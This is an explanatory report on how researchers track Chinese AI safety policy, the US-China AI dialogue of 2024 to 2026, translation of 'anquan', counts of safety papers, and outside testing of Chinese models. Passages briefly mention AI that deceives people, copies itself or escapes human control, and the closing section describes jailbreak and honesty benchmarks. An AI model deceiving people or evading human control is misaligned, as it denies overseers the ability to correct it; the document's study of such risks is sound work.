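# Tracking AI safety in China and proposing cooperation with it: methods and influence

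## Who is involved and what the two governments have agreed

Research organisations in China, the United States and several other countries follow what the Chinese government, Chinese AI companies and Chinese scholars do about the dangers of advanced AI. They translate regulations, read technical papers and test models, and they publish the results for readers who mostly cannot read Chinese. Many of them also propose ways for China and other states to reduce those dangers together. The two activities are linked, because anyone proposing cooperation needs some idea of what Beijing wants and would accept.

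Most of this work concerns China and the United States, whose companies make nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Until recently, there was little official contact between the two governments on AI for the proposals to build on. But in 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time.

### Severe risks and why people think they cross borders

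Proposals for cooperation between Washington and Beijing mostly concern severe AI risks, rather than governments' other worries about AI, such as lost jobs and faked videos. Severe AI risks are large-scale harms that could result from AI helping someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Cyberattacks are the simplest example of how such harms cross borders. Hospitals and banks in different countries run much of the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in one country's systems may also exist in others. A disease engineered with a model's help would spread across borders as infected people travelled. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research institute in Beijing, adds that small groups or even individuals might gain biological capabilities that only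 advanced state laboratories used to have, which would benefit neither country. If a developer lost control of an AI system that could copy itself onto rented computers, the system could spread to other countries. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make all these harms harder to contain because developers cannot recall the models after release.

CISS also describes a danger that exists only between rivals. Because they already distrust each other, one could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack and respond as if it were one.

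Some of these arguments have stronger evidence than others. Cyberattacks cross borders every day, but large-scale loss of control has not happened, so people who prepare for it reason from theory and from smaller failures. Even a government that accepts that these dangers are shared can prefer to build its own defences or stay ahead rather than cooperate.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 dialogue. Track 2 dialogue brings together scholars, former officials and other experts, who speak for themselves and often report back to their governments.

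The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the dialogue's eighth round, held in Beijing over four days in October 2025. The committee, a non-profit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund invited former officials and people from universities, think tanks and industry. The participants spoke off the record about semiconductors and other digital issues. Because the agreement is a Track 2 text, it binds neither government.

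In an article on military AI, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy presents Track 2 dialogue as a supplement to official talks. The center says think tanks, scholars and retired officers keep communication going and build an expert consensus that officials can later use.

### The organisations

Several organisations and publications track AI and technology policy in China. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, follows Chinese AI safety work, tests models and convenes experts. DigiChina is a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. In a typical article, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, its editors asked a group of specialists about the results of the May 2026 summit. ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about AI. ChinaTalk, founded by Jordan Schneider,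 is a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy.

Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in Washington, and the Asia Society, in New York, are policy institutes. They write proposals for governments and host people from both countries.

The Chinese institutes that do comparable work have closer ties to the state. CISS, at Tsinghua University, studies international security and takes part in Track 2 meetings. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai judged that the May summit had helped to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries (Fudan University, 2026). The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The China Academy of Information and Communications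 Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, does policy research and tests models.

Conveners mainly organize meetings. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements.

### The official record, 2024 to December 2026

No signed agreement on AI between the two governments has appeared in public, only announcements. Both governments made some of these in nearly the same words, while others came from one government or from a single official on television. People who cite "what Trump and Xi agreed" can easily miss this difference.

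Official talks began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, supported by the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing wanted the talks mainly to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

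That inference rests largely on who attended, though the readouts (each government's short summary of the meeting) give it some support. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They also wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global rules, which the Americans did not endorse. The two sides issued no joint statement and began no joint project, but both signalled that they wanted to keep talking.

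Biden and Xi came closer to a substantive agreement that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs counts this as the first time that the leaders of both countries formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike, and Chinese scholars have since treated it as common ground. The statement is narrow, covering the decision to use a weapon but not the sensors, communications and planning software that support it. CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to look for red lines instead, meaning uses or capabilities that both agree nobody should develop or allow.

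The official talks then lapsed. Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving them and more occupied with controls on chip exports. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), the deputy director of CISS, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass without official talks. Xiao was writing in early September 2026, after the presidents had agreed to resume the talks but before a new session had taken place.

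That agreement dates from Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and China announced it first. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced one by then. Informal American confirmation came in interviews. Trump told Fox News that the two leaders had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the models. Guo had spoken much more broadly, of AI governance and the common welfare of the international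 community.

The first session took place during trade talks in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI only one sentence, at the end of a report on trade, but in The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), Bessent named AI beside trade as a focus of the day. The Chinese commerce ministry, whose briefing appears in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. An earlier AI dialogue, in Geneva, was held outside that mechanism.

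Diplomats and security officials ran the talks in 2024, and finance and trade officials ran them in 2026. The two governments now discuss AI alongside tariffs, which regularly puts it before senior officials but also makes it easier to trade away. China Daily named no AI specialist among those present.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then issued its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday night. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs followed on Saturday with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight items. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, and they match almost clause for clause.

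| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
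| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Wording this close suggests that officials agreed on a common text and that each government then inserted its own terms. The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the firmest items in the record, even without a signature. The Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" since that month to mean all AI, so the American title does not limit the talks to machines that surpass people. The texts differ slightly on the date, since an October meeting would have satisfied the White House's wording but not Beijing's. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November.

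The White House said that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed no such agreement and wrote "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the two sides to use the safety channel, or what they would tell each other.

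The Chinese ministry added, outside its numbered list, that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum would concern military crises in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some experts thought the working-level arrangements were important.

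Neither government treated the new dialogue as a commitment to restrain AI. At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Beijing on 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo answered that China was willing to keep talking to Washington and wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

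In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the presidents' next meeting, which would take place around the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for a direct alert channel for serious incidents and a dialogue to share testing methods. Reuters reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would include safety evaluations, which test what dangerous things a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Beijing had not mentioned testing in September.

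Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the account of Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so each president kept to his own term. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so "security risks" in an English readout can include what an American would call safety risks. The only agreement Xinhua reported was to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general.

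A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story. The Chinese account contains no such agreement. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with one, but he was saying what the two countries should do, and he did not mention weapons.

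Bessent's own versions also differ in scope. One covered "any military decisions", which would include targeting, logistics and a drone's choice of route. Another covered only "major" military actions, which might exclude most battlefield uses of AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Beijing has not confirmed it and no text has been published, so it rests on an American official's report of a conversation.

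It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither government appears to have published a readout of a separate round by early December. The two sides may have met without announcing it or postponed the exchange. They may also count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, though Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no session on AI. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an online discussion on 23 November, described the two countries as "moving forward" with the dialogue and the incident channel, which suggests that neither was yet complete. No public account gives results from a November round or says that the channel has begun to operate.

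The two presidents' next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026) lists a fourth Trump–Xi meeting there as expected, and the two governments had already said in September that both presidents meant to attend. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that Washington had stripped the substance from the summit's wider agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders. The issues that officials have publicly left for Miami are commercial ones, namely tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of the tariff truce.

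## How researchers follow Chinese AI policy and safety research

The two governments publish little about their talks, so people who want to know how Beijing sees severe AI risks mostly study other material. Much of it is public and in Chinese: party decisions, regulations, draft standards, think-tank reports, journal essays, technical papers and speeches. Researchers have to find the relevant texts, translate them and judge how important each one is. A mistake at any of these steps can make China look more or less worried about AI than it is.

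### Finding and translating documents

Concordia AI keeps databases of Chinese AI policy documents, safety papers and model tests, and writes up new items in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. A typical entry explains who issued a text, summarises it, and gives Concordia AI's interpretation in a separate paragraph labelled "Implications", so readers who distrust the interpretation can still use the summary.

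For ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding lists several Chinese articles, readers vote, and Ding translates the winner. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, the winner was a set of slides from CAICT, although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI. Voting can bring in essays and journalism that a policy tracker would skip, but it also means that Ding translates what interests English-speaking readers, regardless of how much influence the text has in Beijing.

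Researchers can learn more from comparing two versions of a text than from reading only the final one. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compared the final rule on AI "companions", chatbots that offer emotional relationships, with the earlier draft and showed that regulators had softened several requirements and strengthened the protection of children. Web pages disappear, so trackers depend on archives for earlier versions. Ding uses the Internet Archive every week.

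### Which texts carry weight

In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng described how Concordia AI sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Ng placed the decisions of party plenums, the meetings that set the government's overall direction, among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The July 2024 plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Think-tank reports and scholars' essays are less authoritative.

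| Kind of text | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and leaders' speeches | The plenum's call for AI safety oversight, July 2024 | What the leadership wants, but seldom how it will happen |
| Binding rules | The interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 | What companies must do on paper |
| Standards and frameworks | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Which risks regulators and industry may soon test for |
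| Think-tank reports | CAICT's AI safety report, November 2025 | What advisers close to a ministry consider important |
| Scholars' essays | A law professor's proposal for a new AI law | Which ideas people in the debate are discussing |

A policy document's formal authority does not always match its practical force. A plenum decision changes nothing for a company until ministries turn it into rules. TC260's February 2024 technical document on generative AI affects developers through registration, although it looks like advice. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, explains that developers must register public chatbots with the government, and that registration includes testing the model on questions about the risks in that document.

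The official standing of conference documents is the hardest to judge. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech, the organisers released an action plan that included shared safety testing and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) cautioned that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no organisation had been publicly named to carry it out. That November, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to a report warning of threats to human survival. It was written for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, suggested that the report could shape the regulator's views, though this is a guess. It also observed that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, which is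 evidence of what officials chose to stress.

Researchers can check their reading of a single document by following one standards committee for several years. In its February 2024 document, TC260 advised developers to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps with biological weapons. Ng noted that the committee had set no concrete tests for these risks, and that it did not specify them in the first draft of a national standard in May. In September, TC260 discussed them at length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not a formal standard either. In January 2025, the committee put loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks on a draft list of subjects for future standards.

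In 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. It also published a 90-page study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and the study included eight proposals for new standards. By September the committee had produced a third version of the framework. A researcher who had read only the May 2024 draft might have concluded that TC260 had lost interest in severe risks.

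### The trouble with *anquan*

Each of these texts depends on the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to decide which is meant each time. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI uses "safety" for protecting people from harm that AI systems could cause, including accidents and misuse, and "security" for protecting the systems themselves from attack. Where the Chinese could mean either, it writes "safety/security". It counts AI help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons as a safety issue, but leaves out data protection, the protection of model weights, and autonomous weapons.

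Chinese regulators also use the word for a third concern, the security of the political order. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a standard that requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. The standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites a study that found China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

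The risks that a Chinese policy text lists are a better guide to its meaning than the translation of its title. An English reader who sees "AI safety standard" in a headline is unlikely to think of censorship, which the Chinese term can include, though it can also cover more. The official English version of the 2024 plenum decision uses "safety", where translators of some earlier documents chose "security". By itself, that is weak evidence of a broader meaning, because the wording could have been chosen for foreign readers. The decision's content is stronger evidence, because the party placed AI beside biological security, cybersecurity and natural disasters, which involve physical harm as well as political control.

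### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* series is the main attempt to measure the research as well as describe it. The organisation, then called Concordia Consulting, published the first edition in October 2023. It hoped to improve international understanding of Chinese work on AI safety, which it considered limited, according to the summary reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Later editions followed in May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. The 2024 edition has sections on technical research, international governance, domestic governance, company practices, expert views and public opinion.

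For the technical section, staff collect papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They include only papers that study frontier models, which here means mainly large models and AI for scientific research. Concordia AI acknowledges that this excludes many relevant papers on smaller models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is affected most because researchers often use small models for it.

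Staff then sort the papers by subject. Alignment papers are about making a model's behaviour beneficial, and robustness papers are about making a model withstand attacks and disturbances. "Systemic safety" covers wider problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. "Monitoring" includes tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, and work on hidden flaws planted in a model.

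Concordia AI identifies research groups by looking at the last two or three authors of each paper, who probably guided the work. It calls a group "key" if at least one of its researchers appears in that position on three or more papers. The figures below for 2025 and 2026 come from the 2026 edition, as EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported them.

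| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Kind of figure | Key groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average | 13, under an easier rule |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average | 11 |
| 2024 | 18 | Average for the year | 24 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month | No separate count |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month | 28 |

Chinese researchers publish far more on frontier safety than they did in 2023, but these figures don't give a reliable rate of growth. The early figures are averages and the later ones are for single months, and the number of papers can rise sharply before a conference deadline. The count rose 58% from June 2025 to April 2026, but comparing two other months might give a quite different result. Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown, so safety's share of it may not have changed.

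The group counts are even less comparable. The count fell from 13 to 11 because Concordia AI adopted a stricter rule, under which it dropped five groups, merged two and added four. The count then rose to 24 by December 2024. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making safety their main focus, but the December dataset also covered about 20 months, compared with about 13 for the May one. If staff applied the three-paper rule to the whole period each time, some groups would have qualified only because they had longer to publish a third paper.

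It is not always clear which groups count as Chinese, either. The 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant work was done by researchers in the United States. To judge quality, Concordia AI checked whether each group's leading authors had won conference awards or ranked among the most cited scientists in their field. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one had. Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and slow to change. They also describe a scientist's whole career rather than the safety papers.

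### Expert statements and conference visits

Documents lag behind debate, so trackers also collect what experts say. For its review of 2024, Concordia AI used large conferences, international dialogues, state media and CAICT's publications, which it chose for their prominence and influence on policy. It said that it had focused on experts who were worried about frontier risks, and it acknowledged that others disagreed. The collection can therefore show that prominent people hold such worries, but not how common the worries are.

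Counting conference sessions avoids some of that problem, because researchers also count sessions on other subjects. At WAIC, 10 of 133 forums dealt with AI safety and governance in 2023 and 15 of 107 in 2024, so their share rose from about 8% to 14%. There were 16 such forums in 2025. An account based on WAIC alone would miss that the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, had no such session among its AI forums in 2023 or 2024. Researchers can still learn little about a session's content from its title, since a forum on "governance" may be about copyright or fake videos.

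Researchers who attend events in person sometimes learn facts that are not in the documents. Concordia AI's staff heard Li Qiang open WAIC in 2025 and reported that his full speech, which the government did not publish, went into more depth than the official summary. At the same conference, an official of China's state planning agency said that the government had supported the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI called the remark the first public confirmation of official backing. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that little had been publicly reported about the association.

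Interviews give a less official picture, but readers usually cannot tell who is speaking. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, describes conversations in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Most company laboratories treated it as a compliance matter, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. At the same event, Paul Triolo described a growing network of institutions that test AI for safety. He also quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both accounts can be true, since Graylin was describing companies and regulators and Triolo was describing specialist institutes and a speech.

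The people interviewed have interests of their own. Several told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe by leaving Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for testing. They may be right, but they would want the chips even if they were wrong. Another of their claims can be partly checked against later events. In July, laboratory leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to stop releasing open-weight models, although news agencies were reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of advanced models. Graylin suggested that the leaders might not know, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the planned restrictions might be narrow. In October the government proposed export controls, which Concordia AI judged were "not the end of open weight". That best fits Graylin's suggestion that the restrictions might be narrow.

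DigiChina avoids anonymous voices by printing its specialists' comments under their names, so readers can take each contributor's employer into account.

### One CAICT report, two readings

In November 2025 CAICT published a report on AI safety. Concordia AI summarised it within weeks in AI Safety in China, and Ding discussed it in 2026 in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. They were almost certainly reading the same text. Both report that CAICT tested 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.AI) and found one at "controllable" risk, three at low risk, nine at medium and two at high. However, Concordia AI counted 58 pages and Ding 40. Eight issues earlier, Ding's readers had voted for a set of slides with nearly the same title. CAICT contributed to those slides, but they seem to be a separate work.

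Concordia AI selected the material relevant to severe risks. It explained how CAICT classifies and ranks "frontier risks" and gave detailed results for the coding models, including that people without expertise had obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Concordia AI also noted that CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear dangers, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about them in July.

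Ding's takeaways covered weaknesses in Chinese models and how CAICT reports them. Most of the results were anonymous, so readers could not tell which company's model had failed. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. Ding also described an odd fault that could make R1 reason endlessly after a harmless question about paths in a tree. The takeaways do not mention the ranking of loss of control. Ding had told readers he was only halfway through the report, and linked to a translation.

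Concordia AI's summary alone gives the impression of an institute concerned mainly with attack code and long-term dangers. Ding's takeaways give more sense that the institute also polices what models say. Their English wording adds to the difference. Ding writes "safety/security" almost every time, which is awkward but leaves open which is meant. Concordia AI calls the work an "AI safety report" and refers to the tests as both "safety" and "security" evaluations. The tests covered faulty code as well as malware, so neither word alone is adequate.

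CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, gave loss of control "medium-low" priority, and this ranking was the part most likely to be repeated because it can be summarized in one line. CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they are fairly mild but likely, and the technology is already in use. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, scored very high on severity but low on likelihood and technological maturity. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

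This shows that CAICT, a state institute that helps write standards, takes loss of control seriously enough to classify it, but considered it distant in late 2025. Two of the three factors depend on the state of the technology, so CAICT's method would rank the risk higher as AI improves. Critics could fairly object that waiting for a technology to mature is a poor way to handle a danger that people may be unable to reverse.

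CAICT's ranking does not show what the ministry has decided, how much the government spends on the problem or what party leaders believe. It may not even be a stable view within CAICT, which discussed loss of control and weapons-related misuse in reports in 2024, left out most of the weapons dangers in November 2025, and added frontier risks to its own tests in 2026. Other parts of the state have their own views. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control. The statement "China ranks loss of control as a medium-low priority" is therefore misleading, even if the Chinese is translated correctly.

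### Striking documents, borrowed voices and silence

People who track Chinese AI policy publish only part of what they read, and they tend to pick what is surprising. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) sets two statements from September 2026 side by side. Xi said that AI must stay under human control, and the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering". The statements are consistent, since a government can want human control and reject a slowdown, but readers shown only one would get a different impression of China's position from readers shown only the other.

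Missing a document can be as harmful as overrating one. In 2025 Ding concluded that CAICT was narrowing its safety tests, because the updates Ding had found were mostly about hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Ding repeated the point in the issue on the slides. Ding then found the coding tests in the November report and told readers that the conclusion had been wrong. ChinAI deserves credit for the correction, but its readers had a false picture for months because of documents nobody had shown them.

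One way to avoid generalizing from a few good examples is to count every case in a category, including those where nothing was published. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. The figure covers only published results, and some companies may have tested models privately.

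Many Chinese scholars work at state institutions, so foreigners can easily mistake their views for the state's. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued in an essay that the central government should be able to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. Zhou also led the drafting of one of at least three "model" AI laws by groups of scholars. A headline about "China's draft AI law" could refer to any of them, and none is a government bill. Concordia AI's newsletter covered Zhou's essay carefully, noting that he himself saw no consensus among Chinese lawyers on the need for a general AI law.

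An expert's public statements do not necessarily reflect leaders' views, even when the expert has briefed them. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on AI in April 2025. In July he warned publicly that self-improving AI could escape human control. Concordia AI rightly considered the warning notable because of the briefing, but the warning does not show that Zheng told the Politburo the same thing or that its members agreed.

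Some of what trackers most want to know is not public. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI gave up describing companies' internal safety practices for lack of information, and wrote about their public commitments and their leaders' statements instead. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them. It can also be unclear which companies have made a commitment. AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as absent from a second round of commitments, whereas Concordia AI counted all signatories of the first Chinese pledge, including DeepSeek, as still part of the updated one. The disagreement may be about whether a company had to sign again.

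### Money and access

Concordia AI is close to the people it writes about. The Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an interview with two of its leaders, introduces it as independent. Concordia AI also runs a forum at WAIC, a conference with government backing, and has held a workshop with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. It wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory. In its report on the 2025 conference, it then cited the framework as a sign that the laboratory was putting its director's ideas about safety into practice. Concordia AI disclosed that it was a co-author. AI Frontiers also treated the framework as evidence that China is serious about AI safety, and readers who see it cited in both places may not realise that Concordia AI helped write it.

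Chinese rules make it hard for organisations to be completely independent. EconoTimes explains that a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and that money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account. The writer Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", and that the system pushes people towards established institutions or paying customers. EconoTimes found no figures for how much independent groups receive. An organisation in Beijing that lost officials' goodwill would also lose invitations, partners and perhaps its permission to operate.

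Researchers who follow Chinese AI from abroad also depend on others for access and funding. Visitors to WAIC need visas and hosts, and an interviewer who embarrasses a contact may not get a second meeting. Ding relies on a university salary and voluntary subscriptions, which gives ChinAI unusual freedom. Policy institutes in Washington need officials and donors to find their work useful. Lee's employer, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to strengthen America's position in technology, so its staff have reason to see China primarily as a rival.

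Many people who track AI safety in China also want a particular policy. In the introduction to its interview, the Carnegie Council claims that Chinese officials understand AI risk and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". That does not follow, because a government may understand a risk and still prefer to deal with it alone.

Concordia AI's best answer to such doubts is that others can check its work. It publishes its paper database with a guide to the method, states how its samples are skewed, and invites readers to judge the papers for themselves. It has also reported things that its partners might prefer to leave out. In its account of the 2025 conference, it called companies' descriptions of their safety practices "relatively generic", and in its review of 2024, it noted that there had been no news since July of a safety laboratory announced by Shanghai's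 government.

Researchers can also check Concordia AI's reporting against that of groups with no access to protect. China Media Project and Human Rights in China treat political control as central to Chinese AI safety policy. Concordia AI reports the same control, and states plainly that registration tests cover violations of core socialist values, but gives more space to biological misuse and loss of control. The three largely agree on the facts but differ in emphasis, so a reader who follows only one of them will get a lopsided idea of what *anquan* means to the people who regulate AI in China.

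## How outsiders test the safety of Chinese models

Policy documents and company pledges show what people in China intend to do about AI risk, but not how a model responds when someone asks it for help with a cyberattack. Companies seldom publish that information. Of the 857 Chinese models that SemiAnalysis examined, 813 had no safety disclosure, according to China Economic Review. Several organisations therefore run their own tests, including Concordia AI, the Chinese state institute CAICT, and the American and British governments' AI institutes.

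Most outsiders use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers score the same way for every model. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as exploiting a flaw in a program. Safeguard benchmarks measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including when a user tries to get around the refusal (jailbreaking). The most worrying models score high on capability and low on safeguards.

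### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to follow models from 15 developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its summary of the first results, *10 key insights* (2025), gives two reasons for building it. Developers' own assessments follow no common standard, and one-off tests by outsiders cannot show how risks change. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. These are some of its benchmarks, with the results from the first report:

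| Area | Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CyberSecEval2 (exploit test) | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year |
| Cyber | CyBench | Solving hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Correcting laboratory procedures | Four models beat human experts |
| Biology | SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
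| Chemistry | WMDP-Chem | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | Scores rose slightly |
| Chemistry | SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful requests | 30% of models refused more than 80% of requests, and 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| Misuse in general | StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% below 60 |
| Loss of control | MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models below 50 |

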